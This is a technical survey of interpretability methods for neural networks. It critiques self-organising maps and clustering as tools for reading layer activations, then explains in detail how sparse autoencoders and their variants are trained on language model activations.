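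For the two classes the network had to predict, relative entropy ranged from 0.039 to 0.52 and rose from the embedding layer to the fully connected layer. Painters from Antwerp and New York City, however, stood out in the embedding layer, which d'Aquin attributes to a distinctive vocabulary in their biographies. Painters from Florence stood out in the fully connected layer, so the network may have used something about them in its prediction. Many of the highest-scoring categories were about places or personal attributes, such as "American women painters" or "Jewish painters", and fewer were about the kind of work, such as "landscape artists". d'Aquin suggests that a small model trained on poor data relied on crude and possibly biased predictors.

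A high relative entropy doesn't mean that any single node stands for the concept. Suppose a concept makes up 10 per cent of the data and spreads evenly over half the nodes, while the whole dataset covers all nodes evenly. D is again 0.69, but four out of five inputs at each of the concept's nodes don't belong to the concept. Finding a node that a person could name requires a measure for single nodes. d'Aquin tried the highest F-measure of any node, which combines the share of the node's inputs that belong to the concept with the share of the concept's inputs that reach the node. In the painter network, this measure changed in very different ways for the two classes, and d'Aquin used only relative entropy to compare other concepts.

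### How d'Aquin chose the measure

The other candidate measures were the inverse of the entropy of the concept's distribution, and the cosine distance between that distribution and the base distribution. Nobody knows independently how well a layer represents a concept, so d'Aquin judged the measures by two requirements. A measure should show the target classes becoming better represented towards the output, and it should follow a similar course for both classes. In the painter network, only relative entropy met both requirements.

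The assumption is reasonable for target classes, because the network has to separate them by the end. But it supports the measure less than it seems to, for several reasons.

A later layer computes its vector from the earlier ones, so it can't contain information about the class that they lacked. But the class can have a larger effect on the distances between vectors in the later layer, and a map reflects these distances. An early layer can therefore score low even if it contains all the information about the class, because that information has less effect on the distances there.

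d'Aquin also averaged the activations of the embedding and recurrent layers over the words of the biography before mapping them, whereas the fully connected layer needed no averaging. Some of the rise could come from this difference.

Agreement between the two classes is also weak evidence, because together they make up the whole dataset. A node that attracts more than its share of museum painters must attract less than its share of the others, so the two classes' relative entropies from the base distribution tend to rise together. This link is loose for large differences, and the cosine distance failed the test despite having a similar link. The test is also easy to pass with only three layers, since a measure unrelated to representation would put them in the expected order one time in six.

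The assumption that classes become more prominent from layer to layer applies only to target classes. Training a network to predict museum holdings would not obviously make nationality more prominent, so the measure's success on target classes does not show that it works for nationality.

None of the four measures uses the grid, so swapping the positions of any two nodes would leave all four scores unchanged. d'Aquin justified the inverse entropy by saying that a well-represented concept should occupy a small area of the map, but ten scattered nodes give the same entropy as ten adjacent ones. The grid matters for the heat maps that d'Aquin inspected by eye, and it affects where the prototypes end up in training. But 225 k-means prototypes could replace the map for computing the scores.

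### Age, gender and ethnicity

d'Aquin repeated the analysis on a larger network, the image classifier ResNet18 with an added layer, retrained to estimate a person's age from a photograph. Its average error was 6.44 years. After dividing the ages into three groups, d'Aquin found that relative entropy still broadly met the requirements. Gender and ethnicity, which played no part in the training labels, also left traces in the maps. One gender scored higher than the other in the last layer, and both scored lower in the second stage of the network than elsewhere.

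Ethnicity had a higher relative entropy than gender on average, so d'Aquin concluded that it seemed to matter more to the model when predicting age, but warned that the ethnic groups in the data might differ in age. Another problem with the comparison is that the highest possible score depends on the size of the group. The concept's examples are part of the whole dataset, so a concept with a share *s* of the data cannot score above ln(1/*s*). That limit is 0.69 for a gender that makes up half the photographs and 2.30 for an ethnic group that makes up a tenth. The genders could therefore score lower than a small ethnic group even if the layer separated the genders perfectly and the ethnic group only partly.

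### Small groups score high by chance

Chance also gives small groups an advantage. Even a small group of painters picked at random would differ from the base distribution, and because relative entropy can't be negative, these differences never cancel out. d'Aquin did not correct for this. The estimate that follows is not d'Aquin's.

Suppose *n* examples land on *K* nodes at random, following the base distribution, and the share at node *i* differs from *q*ᵢ by a small error *e*ᵢ. Then

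D ≈ ½ Σ *e*ᵢ² / *q*ᵢ

The average of *e*ᵢ² is *q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ)/*n*. Putting this in and adding up over the nodes gives an average D of

(*K* − 1) / 2*n*

d'Aquin's data contained 151 French painters, and the map had 225 nodes, so the formula gives 224/302, or about 0.74. A random group of 151 painters could thus score higher than either target class did in any layer. These figures use natural logarithms. With base-2 logarithms the chance score would be 1.07, so the conclusion does not depend on which kind d'Aquin used.

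The approximation is rough at this size. It assumes that each error is small compared with the expected share, but with 151 painters on 225 nodes the average node should receive two-thirds of a painter. It will actually receive none, one or occasionally more, and at least 74 nodes must stay empty. If all nodes are equally popular, one can calculate the average exactly:

| Examples in the group | Formula | Exact average |
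|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.60 | 2.48 |
| 30 | 3.73 | 2.10 |
| 151 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 2,416 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

On a real map, some nodes are matched much more often than others, which lowers the chance score. If nearly all painters mapped to 100 of the 225 nodes, the formula would give 0.33 for the French group. The right correction therefore depends on the map and can differ between layers.

The data include 2,416 painters whose work hangs in a major museum. Chance explains at most about 0.05 of their score, so the rise to 0.52 for the target classes is real, although the lowest value, 0.039, may be mostly chance. The comparison of artistic movements and categories is much less reliable, because d'Aquin included movements with just over 20 painters and categories with as few as 30, and chance alone could put groups this small near the top of the ranking. Following one concept from layer to layer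 is safer because the group size stays the same, but a layer whose vectors spread over more nodes will still score higher by chance.

Comparing the French painters with random subsets of equal size would correct for this. One would draw, say, a thousand random groups of 151 painters, run each through the same map and calculate its relative entropy. The average score is the chance level for that map, whichever nodes are popular. Subtracting it from the French painters' score leaves the part that needs an explanation, and the spread of the random scores shows whether that part is larger than chance would produce. To compare concepts of different sizes, one could use the same number of examples for each, which would also remove the differences in the upper limit.

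### Classes gather in deep layers

Lee and Vijayan used a measure that does depend on the grid. They studied four classifiers trained on ImageNet (ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG19 and DenseNet121) and trained a map at each of four depths, using 50,000 images, 50 from each of the 1,000 classes. Most of their results come from maps of 20 by 20 nodes with opposite edges joined, and varying the grid from 10 to 40 nodes a side made little difference.

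For each image they recorded the ten best-matching nodes and measured their grid distance from the centre of the image's class. In both ResNets these distances were much shorter in deep layers than in early ones. The same was true for 50,000 validation images not used to train the maps, and for versions of ResNet50 trained on three smaller image collections. Misclassified images lay further from the centre of their true class than correctly classified ones.

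Lee and Vijayan's printed update rule mistakenly uses an input distance instead of the grid distance. The error is probably only in the text, because they trained their maps with an existing software package.

The tighter grouping fits the usual account of image classifiers, in which early layers respond to edges and textures and later ones to whole objects. Lee and Vijayan don't report repeating the calculation with shuffled class labels, which would be needed to measure how strong the grouping is. If images in a deep layer map to fewer nodes, even randomly assembled classes will look tighter there.

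Lee and Vijayan also found that the prototypes all pointed in nearly the same direction in early layers but diverged in deep layers. They propose that a network first compresses its inputs into similar vectors and then spreads them out. They tested this idea with adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to mislead the classifier. On 500 images, these changes reduced the accuracy of ResNet18 from 77.8 to 3.6 per cent and that of ResNet50 from 93.0 to 6.6 per cent. The best-matching nodes hardly moved in the first stage but moved much further in the fourth. Random noise of similar size left the accuracy unchanged and had little effect on the nodes at any depth. This comparison shows that the maps respond to a disturbance that affects the network's output.

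The similarity of the early prototypes may have a simpler explanation. Lee and Vijayan describe each channel partly by its centre of mass, the average position of its activity. If they measured this in grid positions, a typical value would be about 28 in the first stage of ResNet18, which is 56 positions wide, and 3.5 in the fourth, which is 7 wide. A large number shared by all vectors makes their directions similar. The cosine distance between (28, 1, 0) and (28, 0, 1) is 0.001, whereas between (3.5, 1, 0) and (3.5, 0, 1) it is 0.075, although the two vectors differ by the same amount in both pairs. Subtracting the mean vector before measuring the angles would show how much of the effect remains. Lee and Vijayan also caution that their results may not carry over to transformers, the networks behind current language models.

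### Maps that arrange neurons

A map can also arrange the neurons of a layer instead of its inputs. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps*, Krug, Ratul and colleagues (2022) aimed to make pictures of a layer that resemble maps of brain activity. For each of 128 neurons in a network trained on handwritten digits, they calculated the average activation on each digit minus the average over all digits, which gave ten numbers per neuron. A 12-by-12 map then gave each neuron a position based on these numbers. Colouring the neurons by their activation on one digit produced a picture of the layer's activity for that digit.

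They compared eleven ways of placing the neurons. The self-organising map split groups of neurons that were active together into several regions, because nothing in its training keeps similar prototypes from ending up far apart. UMAP, which lays out high-dimensional data in two dimensions while keeping close neighbours together, gave the best overall results when followed by a step that spaced the neurons evenly. Adding the same step to the self-organising map gave middling results on the simpler of two test networks. The scores measured how smooth the pictures were and whether they contained a few large regions, so they reflect how easy the pictures are to read more than what they mean.

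Krug and colleagues then used the UMAP layout to look for racial bias in VGG16, an image classifier. They compared photographs of faces from seven racial categories with seven random groups of photographs. The resulting pictures were clearly easier to tell apart for the racial categories than for the random groups, except that one category looked like a random group. D'Aquin's analysis lacks a random baseline like this, although Krug and colleagues compared the pictures by eye. They stress that a visible difference in a layer doesn't mean that a system using the layer will be biased.

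An earlier project trained a speech recogniser so that neighbouring filters were similar. *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition with Learned Topographic Filter Maps* (2019) reports that features were still spread over too many regions, and that inputs optimised to activate one region showed no interpretable pattern.

### Atlases and clusters

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, used a different method to produce something that looks much like a self-organising map. They ran a million images through InceptionV1 and took the activation vector at one random position in each. They then arranged the vectors on a plane with UMAP and divided the plane into a grid. For each cell, they averaged the vectors and generated an image that would produce an activation similar to the average. In a middle layer, one area of the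 atlas contained animal heads, another contained text, and images of the ground under animals' feet changed gradually into images of beaches and water.

The atlas also led to predictions about the network's behaviour. In a late layer, one of the cells that supported "great white shark" resembled a baseball, apparently because red stitching looks like a shark's teeth and gums. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale made the network classify it as a great white shark. Ten such patches, each tried on 1,000 images, changed the classification to the intended class in about two images out of five. This is stronger evidence than any of the studies with self-organising maps offers, because it connects a pattern in the network's activations to its behaviour. Carter and colleagues could not find such a patch for some pairs of classes.

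Carter and colleagues also tried k-means and judged its prototypes less interpretable than the atlas cells, though they describe this as a subjective impression. One advantage of k-means is that its prototypes lie close to groups of real activation vectors, whereas the average of an atlas cell may not. Like self-organising maps, the atlas is limited by showing common combinations of features but not the individual features. Its layout also depends on the settings of UMAP, and they found the atlases of two slightly different models hard to compare.

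Reducing activations to two dimensions can also hide the shape of the data. *TopoAct* (2019) describes a system that groups 300,000 activation vectors from InceptionV1 and connects the groups in graphs. These graphs contained branches and loops that are hard to detect in ordinary two-dimensional layouts.

Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, clustered the activation vectors of whole layers directly. Their algorithm, HDBSCAN, groups vectors in dense regions and leaves out isolated ones. In a late layer of one classifier, they found a cluster of images of people holding fish, and almost all the training photographs of one species, the tench, turned out to be pictures of this kind. When they showed a selection of clusters to eight machine-learning practitioners, most gave similar names, such as "winged animals" or "yellow butterfly". Early layers produced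 fewer clusters, and these were harder to interpret.

Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, examined how many inputs such clusters cover. In two layers of ResNet-50, the original method with the recommended settings left 73 to 95 per cent of the images outside any cluster. A different rule for selecting clusters left out fewer images. In a network that decodes radio signals, they found no distinct clusters, because the activation vectors formed a continuum that followed the signal-to-noise ratio.

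A self-organising map would not have revealed this problem, since it assigns every vector to a node whether or not the data form groups. The clusters that Bäuerle and colleagues displayed may represent a small, unusually well-grouped part of the layer, whereas a map's nodes also cover vectors that belong to no clear group. A map might still be useful for the radio receiver, because neighbouring nodes could follow the continuum from noisy to clear signals. But the boundaries between those nodes would be arbitrary, so it would be a mistake to name each node as a separate concept. HDBSCAN can miss groups in high-dimensional data, so a large share of unclustered vectors does not prove that a layer has no groups.

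### Language models and missing comparisons

Research on what language models represent has made little use of self-organising maps. *GENIUS* (2025), which describes a system of AI agents for setting up scientific simulations, includes a 10-by-10-node map trained on vectors representing users' prompts. The map was meant to check how varied the prompts were, and it gives no information about the layers of the model that answered them.

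Nobody appears to have compared a self-organising map, k-means and a sparse autoencoder on the same activations, though some studies make part of the comparison. *Clustering for Explainability* (Lambert, Soni and colleagues, 2024) tested four clustering algorithms, but not a self-organising map, on the last layer of a ResNet-50 classifier, grouping channels that responded in similar places within each image. K-means did best, with an average silhouette score (a measure of how well separated the clusters are) of 0.64. Two of the others scored 0.61 and 0.62. The study's measures reward compact, separate clusters, which is close to what k-means is designed to produce.

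*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) compares k-means, sparse autoencoders and other methods on transformer activations, pairing each labelled concept with the unit that best detects it on validation data. A self-organising map with as many nodes as k-means has prototypes would fit easily into this comparison. One could also add an untrained map whose prototypes are randomly chosen activation vectors. If it detected the concepts as well as the trained map, the trained map's performance would be due to the network's activations and the number of nodes, not to its training.

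## How a sparse autoencoder is trained on activations

Sparse autoencoders build on 1996 work by Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who looked for a set of small patterns that could be combined, a few at a time, to rebuild any patch of a natural photograph. The patterns they found resembled the bars and edges that cells in the visual cortex respond to.

Sparse coding alternates between two problems. The inner problem is to find a code with few non-zero weights for each input, given the dictionary, and the outer problem is to improve the dictionary, given the codes. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) describes the inner problem as the bottleneck, because no formula solves it directly and the usual algorithms need many steps for every input. The small network in a sparse autoencoder replaces these steps with a single pass.

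Lee Sharkey and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders in 2022 to take features out of superposition, and Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2023. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) gave the most detailed early description of the training method, using a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They first tried several of the classic step-by-step methods, but preferred the autoencoder, partly because it can be trained on billions of vectors and partly because they worried that a stronger method might recover features that the network itself could not access.

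### Collecting the activation vectors

Training goes as follows:

1. Choose a layer and a site within it.
2. Run the network on a large amount of text, store the activation vectors and shuffle them.
3. Scale the vectors to a standard length.
4. Encode a batch of vectors, which gives a code for each.
5. Decode the codes into reconstructions.
6. Compute the loss and adjust all weights to reduce it.
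7. Return every decoder direction to length one.
8. Revive dead latents from time to time, and return to step 4 with another batch.

A sparse autoencoder can be trained on activations from several sites in a layer of a language model. The layer's attention part moves information between tokens, and its MLP part, which contains the neurons, processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream, the vector that runs between the layers. Bricken and colleagues used the MLP neurons. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used the residual stream, three quarters of the way through the smallest GPT-2 and five sixths of the way through GPT-4. They expected a late layer to contain many features without yet being specialised in predicting the next token.

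Bricken and colleagues ran their model on 40 million pieces of text and collected the activation vectors of 250 tokens from each, ten billion vectors in all. Each vector has 512 numbers, so at two bytes per number the full set takes up about ten terabytes. They shuffled the vectors so that each batch of 8,192 came from many different texts. They then trained the autoencoder for a million steps without using any vector twice.

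Scaling the activations matters because the loss adds a squared error to a penalty that is not squared. If all vectors became ten times longer, the squared error would grow a hundredfold and the penalty only tenfold, so with the same coefficient the penalty would count for a tenth as much relative to the error. The recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) multiplies every vector by one constant, chosen so that vectors of *n* numbers have an average length of √*n*. Gao and colleagues instead subtract the mean of each vector's coordinates and scale each vector separately to length one, which discards differences in length between tokens.

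### Encoding and decoding

Each latent *i* has an encoder direction **e**ᵢ, a bias *c*ᵢ and a decoder direction **d**ᵢ, which is its atom. For an activation vector **a**, the autoencoder computes

*z*ᵢ = ReLU(**e**ᵢ·(**a** − **b**) + *c*ᵢ)

**â** = **b** + *z*₁**d**₁ + … + *z*ₘ**d**ₘ

where *m* is the width. The encoder subtracts the vector **b** and the decoder adds it back, which moves the origin to the middle of the data. Bricken and colleagues start **b** at the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the activation vectors. With 512 neurons and a width of 4,096, the autoencoder has about 4.2 million adjustable numbers.

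Cunningham and colleagues tied the weights, so that each latent used one direction for both encoding and decoding. Bricken and colleagues let the two differ, which helps when atoms are similar. Suppose two atoms are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the input is the first atom. A tied encoder returns 1 and 0.8, although only the first atom is present. An untied encoder with directions (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67) returns 1 and 0. Each of these directions is tilted away from the other atom. Bricken and colleagues saw the same tilt in three latents that responded to different kinds of base64 text, a way of writing data as letters and digits.

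Separate encoder weights do not always help. Take three unit directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

**d**₁ = (1, 0), **d**₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), **d**₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose three features have unit vectors **d**₁, **d**₂ and **d**₃ as their directions, and the dot product of any two is −0.5. For the input 2**d**₁, a tied encoder without biases computes 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so one latent reconstructs the input exactly. For the input **d**₁ + **d**₂, the encoder computes 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Each of the two features halves the value of the other's latent, so the reconstruction is half the input.

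Doubling the encoder weights would fix the second case but turn 2**d**₁ into 4**d**₁. No other encoder direction works for all combinations either. The first latent would have the same value with and without **d**₂ or **d**₃ only if its encoder direction were perpendicular to both, and the only such vector in a plane is the zero vector. A one-pass encoder therefore works well only if features overlap little or rarely occur together.

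### The loss, and why weights shrink

Bricken and colleagues minimise the average of

loss = ‖**a** − **â**‖² + λ(*z*₁ + … + *z*ₘ)

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, raises the loss for each active latent, so a larger λ leaves fewer of them active. Penalising the number of active latents would be more direct, but that number changes in jumps, so it has no gradient for training to follow. Values of λ from different papers are hard to compare because some researchers sum the squared error over the coordinates and others, including Bricken and colleagues, average it.

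The L1 penalty also reduces the weights of the latents that stay active, an effect known as shrinkage. Take the input 2**d**₁ again, with λ = 0.4. One latent with weight *z* has the loss

(2 − *z*)² + 0.4*z*

which is smallest at *z* = 1.8. The loss there is 0.76, compared with 0.80 at the correct weight of 2. An isolated latent always loses λ/2 in this way, and a feature weaker than λ/2 vanishes from the code.

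The penalty shrinks the weights more when the directions partly cancel. For **d**₁ + **d**₂ with an equal weight *z* on both latents, the loss is (1 − *z*)² + 0.8*z*, and the best weight is 0.6 instead of 1. This happens because the penalty applies to the correct code's total weight of 2, but that code reconstructs a vector of length 1.

The penalty also has a loophole. Halving every weight and doubling the length of every decoder direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the penalty. This is why Bricken and colleagues keep each decoder direction at length one. Simply resetting the length after every step works slightly worse, because the optimiser, Adam, adapts its steps to past gradients, including the part that the reset cancels. They therefore remove that part from the gradient **g** of each decoder direction **d** before taking the step:

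**g** ← **g** − (**g**·**d**)**d**

Anthropic's 2024 recipe lets the lengths of the decoder directions vary. In the penalty, it multiplies each weight by the length of its decoder direction, so halving the weight and doubling the length leaves the penalty unchanged. The team considered this its most important improvement on the 2023 recipe, but still listed shrinkage as an unsolved problem.

### Separating detection from strength

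In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, one number determines both whether a latent is active and how strongly. Only the first decision needs a sparsity penalty. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore compute a gate and a magnitude separately:

*g*ᵢ = **e**ᵢ·(**a** − **b**) + *c*ᵢ

*z*ᵢ = ReLU(*s*ᵢ**e**ᵢ·(**a** − **b**) + *c*′ᵢ) if *g*ᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise

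The two share an encoder direction but have different biases, and the positive factor *s*ᵢ lets the magnitude differ in scale. The loss has three terms:

loss = ‖**a** − **â**‖² + λ Σ ReLU(*g*ᵢ) + ‖**a** − **â**′‖²

Here **â**′ is a second reconstruction that uses the positive gate values as weights. The third term is necessary because a gate that is either open or closed gives no gradient, so the penalty alone would push all gates shut. This term does not change the decoder directions. In the example of 2**d**₁, the gate value still shrinks to 1.8, but the magnitude can be 2 if its bias is 0.2 higher.

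The Gated autoencoder needed about half as many active latents as ordinary autoencoders for a similar reconstruction on language models with up to 7 billion parameters. It takes up to 50 per cent more computation to train, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ordinary autoencoders 50 per cent more latents in this comparison. They also argue that enlarging the shrunken weights after training is not enough, because the penalty can distort the directions as well.

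### Dead latents

A ReLU latent dies when the value going into the ReLU is negative for every input. Its output and gradient are then always zero, so ordinary training cannot reactivate it.

Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents by resampling them. At four points in training, they identified latents that had not activated for 12,500 steps, or about 100 million vectors. For each one, they drew an activation vector at random, with probability proportional to the square of its loss. They scaled that vector to length one and used it as the latent's new decoder direction. They gave the latent's encoder vector the same direction at a fifth of the usual length, and set its bias to zero, so that the revived latent would be only weakly active at first. Resampling produced more latents that looked interpretable, but it also caused sudden jumps in the loss, and doing it too often made training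 diverge.

By 2024, Anthropic had reported fewer than 1 per cent dead latents without resampling. In its new training method, each encoder direction starts parallel to its decoder direction, and λ rises from zero over the first 5 per cent of training. The team did not test every change separately, so it is unclear how much each one helped.

Gao and colleagues removed the L1 penalty. Their TopK autoencoder keeps the *K* largest encoder values for each input, sets the rest to zero and minimises only the squared error. Without the penalty, the weights do not shrink. For example, with *K* = 1, the input 2**d**₁ gets a weight of exactly 2. *K* also sets the number of active latents directly, whereas λ controls it loosely. Anthropic describes cases in which training twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error and the L1 penalty by less than 1 per cent but lowered L0 by 30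 per cent.

TopK does not prevent dead latents, because a latent that never ranks among the *K* largest receives no gradient. In Gao and colleagues' tests, up to 90 per cent of latents died when they took no countermeasures. Their remedy is an auxiliary loss. Let **r** = **a** − **â** be the part of the input that the active latents fail to rebuild. The autoencoder picks the dead latents with the largest encoder values, typically 512 of them, and uses them to compute a reconstruction **r̂** of this remainder. The full loss is

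loss = ‖**a** − **â**‖² + α‖**r** − **r̂**‖²

with α usually 1/32. Dead latents thus get a gradient towards directions that the others miss, at about 10 per cent more computation. Combined with encoder directions that start parallel to the decoder directions, this left only 7 per cent dead in an autoencoder with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4. An earlier one for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive.

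These remedies, more than TopK itself, explain the low number of dead latents, since Gao and colleagues also found few in the comparison ReLU autoencoders they trained with resampling or a gradually rising penalty. The number also depends on the definition. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not activated for ten million tokens. Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of latents that were active on roughly one token in ten million, and almost none of these were interpretable. The definition can miss such latents, though they are just as useless as dead ones.

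### Equal budgets for unequal inputs

TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, although some tokens plausibly have more features than others. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, instead apply the limit to a whole batch, keeping the *n* × *K* largest encoder values across a batch of *n* vectors.

Suppose the largest encoder values are 5, 0.3 and 0.2 for one vector and 4, 3 and 2.5 for another. With *K* = 2, TopK keeps 5 and 0.3 for the first vector and 4 and 3 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest of all six, which leaves one active latent for the first vector and three for the second. Activation vectors with large norms tend to have larger encoder values, so BatchTopK may give them a larger share of the active latents regardless of how many features they contain.

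During training, a token's code depends on the other tokens in the batch. To avoid this after training, Bussmann and colleagues average the smallest value kept in each of several batches and use the result as a fixed threshold for all latents. In one trained autoencoder, the number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80, and the token that marks the beginning of a text activated very few.

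BatchTopK reconstructed the activations of GPT-2 and the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 more accurately than TopK at the same average L0. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether BatchTopK's latents were easier to interpret.

### A learned threshold

Another remedy for shrinkage is to give each latent its own threshold. Suppose two atoms have a dot product of 0.3, and the input is twice the first atom. A tied encoder gives the second latent a value of 0.6, although its feature is absent. A ReLU with a bias of −0.6 removes this false signal but also reduces a genuine value of 2 to 1.4. JumpReLU sets values at or below a threshold θ to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. With θ = 0.6, the false signal disappears and the genuine value remains 2.

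Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train such an autoencoder with a penalty on the number of active latents:

loss = ‖**a** − **â**‖² + λ × (number of *z*ᵢ above 0)

The difficulty is how to learn the thresholds. For any one input, a tiny change in θᵢ usually changes nothing, and occasionally it switches a latent on or off, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The average loss over all inputs, however, changes smoothly. If *u*ᵢ is the latent's value before the threshold, the slope of the average loss is

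(E[2θᵢ**d**ᵢ·(**a** − **â**) | *u*ᵢ = θᵢ] − λ) × *p*ᵢ(θᵢ)

where E[… | *u*ᵢ = θᵢ] is the average over inputs exactly at the threshold and *p*ᵢ(θᵢ) is the density of values there. Raising the threshold slightly switches off the borderline activations. The first term in the brackets is the reconstruction error that this adds, and λ is the penalty that it saves.

A finite batch has no values exactly at the threshold, so training averages over values in a narrow window around it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a window 0.001 wide, for data scaled to a mean squared length of 1. A narrower window makes the estimates noisier, while a wider one biases them.

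For an isolated latent, switching off an activation of size θ adds θ² to the squared error and lowers the sparsity penalty by λ. The threshold therefore settles at √λ, or about 0.63 when λ is 0.4. The input 2**d**₁ keeps its full weight of 2. An input of 0.5**d**₁ gets a weight of 0, whereas the L1 penalty would have reduced its weight to 0.3.

In tests on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately than Gated autoencoders at the same L0, and matched or slightly beat TopK. Compared with Gated autoencoders, they produced more latents that were active on over a tenth of tokens, and these tended to be harder to interpret. Such latents made up less than 0.06 per cent of the total (fewer than 80 in a dictionary of 131,072).

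JumpReLU and BatchTopK are more closely matched. Bussmann and colleagues found BatchTopK better on GPT-2. On the smaller Gemma 2 model, BatchTopK also had lower reconstruction error, but JumpReLU did less damage to the model's predictions except at an L0 of 16, the lowest tested. BatchTopK lets users choose L0 in advance, whereas with a JumpReLU autoencoder that uses a simple penalty, they have to retrain with different values of λ until they reach the L0 they want.

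### Nested dictionaries

All the rules so far favour codes with few active latents, and in a wide dictionary this can stop general latents from activating on some of the words they should cover. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. An autoencoder with 300 latents had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an autoencoder with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily", which had its own latent. The "Lily" latent can include the direction for female words in its atom, so the code needs one active latent instead of two. This is called feature absorption, and it makes the general latent an unreliable detector of female words.

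A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the Russian nesting dolls, trains several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next. For a list of sizes *M*, such as 300 and 1,000, the loss is

loss = Σ ‖**a** − (**b** + *z*₁**d**₁ + … + *z*ₛ**d**ₛ)‖², summed over the sizes *s* in *M*

plus the auxiliary loss for dead latents. The first 300 latents have to rebuild every vector without help from the other 700. If the latent for "Lily" is number 800, leaving "Lily" out of the general latent would increase the error of the smaller dictionary. General latents therefore tend to come first and specialised ones later. The sizes can be fixed or drawn at random for each batch, and the method works with any rule for choosing active latents. Bussmann and colleagues used BatchTopK for their tests on Gemma 2.

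Nesting makes the reconstruction slightly less accurate at the same L0. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test on artificial data, reports that dead latents increased at low L0 in BatchTopK autoencoders, and especially in Matryoshka ones, despite the auxiliary loss. A version of that loss adapted to the nested dictionaries helped. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting also does not ensure that the same latents reappear when training is repeated.

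### Encoding in several steps

Costa and colleagues return to the older approach of building the code step by step. Their autoencoder uses matching pursuit, an algorithm from 1993:

1. Start with the whole input (minus the bias) as the remainder.
2. Find the atom with the largest dot product with the remainder.
3. Add this dot product to the atom's weight, and subtract the same amount of the atom from the remainder.
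4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

The three directions in the plane show why this helps. For **d**₁ + **d**₂, the one-pass encoder returned 0.5 and 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25. Matching pursuit starts with a tie between **d**₁ and **d**₂. If it picks **d**₁ first, it continues like this:

| Step | Atom chosen | Weight on **d**₁ | Weight on **d**₂ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
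| 1 | **d**₁ | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 2 | **d**₂ | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 3 | **d**₁ | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 4 | **d**₂ | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.01 |

Further steps bring both weights closer to the correct value of 1. For 2**d**₁, the first step already gives the exact result. The method uses the atoms for both encoding and decoding, so it has no separate encoder weights.

Using a dictionary of 1,000 atoms, Costa and colleagues' step-by-step autoencoder reconstructed MNIST digits better than four one-pass autoencoders at every sparsity level they tried. The atoms that contributed most resembled whole digits and tended to come early in the sequence, while later steps added details of the pen strokes. However, the encoder compares the part of the input not yet reconstructed with the whole dictionary at each step, so ten steps take about ten times as much computation as one pass. The method also raises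 Bricken and colleagues' earlier concern that the network's next layer may be unable to read a feature that takes several steps to extract.

### Atoms close to real data

In every variant so far, training can move an atom anywhere in the space. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, see this freedom as one reason why two training runs that differ only in their random start can produce quite different dictionaries. An atom may also point in a direction that has nothing to do with the network's real activations. Their archetypal autoencoder requires every atom to be a weighted mean of activation vectors:

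**d**ᵢ = *w*ᵢ₁**a**₁ + … + *w*ᵢₙ**a**ₙ, with all *w*ᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and *w*ᵢ₁ + … + *w*ᵢₙ = 1

Training then adjusts the weights *w* instead of the atoms. The constraint affects only the decoder, so it works with TopK, JumpReLU or any other rule for computing the code. On image models, the resulting dictionaries were about as stable as those from classical methods. A relaxed version, which lets atoms deviate slightly from the weighted means, also matched the reconstructions of ordinary sparse autoencoders.

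The strict constraint can exclude a correct atom. Suppose a feature **c** for commas occurs only with a feature **p** for punctuation. The data then contain **p** and **p** + **c** but never **c** alone, and no weighted mean of **p** and **p** + **c** has the direction of **c**. The dictionary can include a latent for "punctuation that is a comma", but not one for what distinguishes a comma from other punctuation.

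### What is in use in 2026

TopK and JumpReLU dominate the large public releases. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, compare five of them, including their own for the chat versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models:

| Release | Language models | Sites | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | residual stream, attention, MLP | TopK |
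| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | residual stream, attention, MLP | JumpReLU |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | residual stream, attention, MLP | JumpReLU |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | residual stream | TopK |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3, chat versions | residual stream, attention, MLP | JumpReLU |

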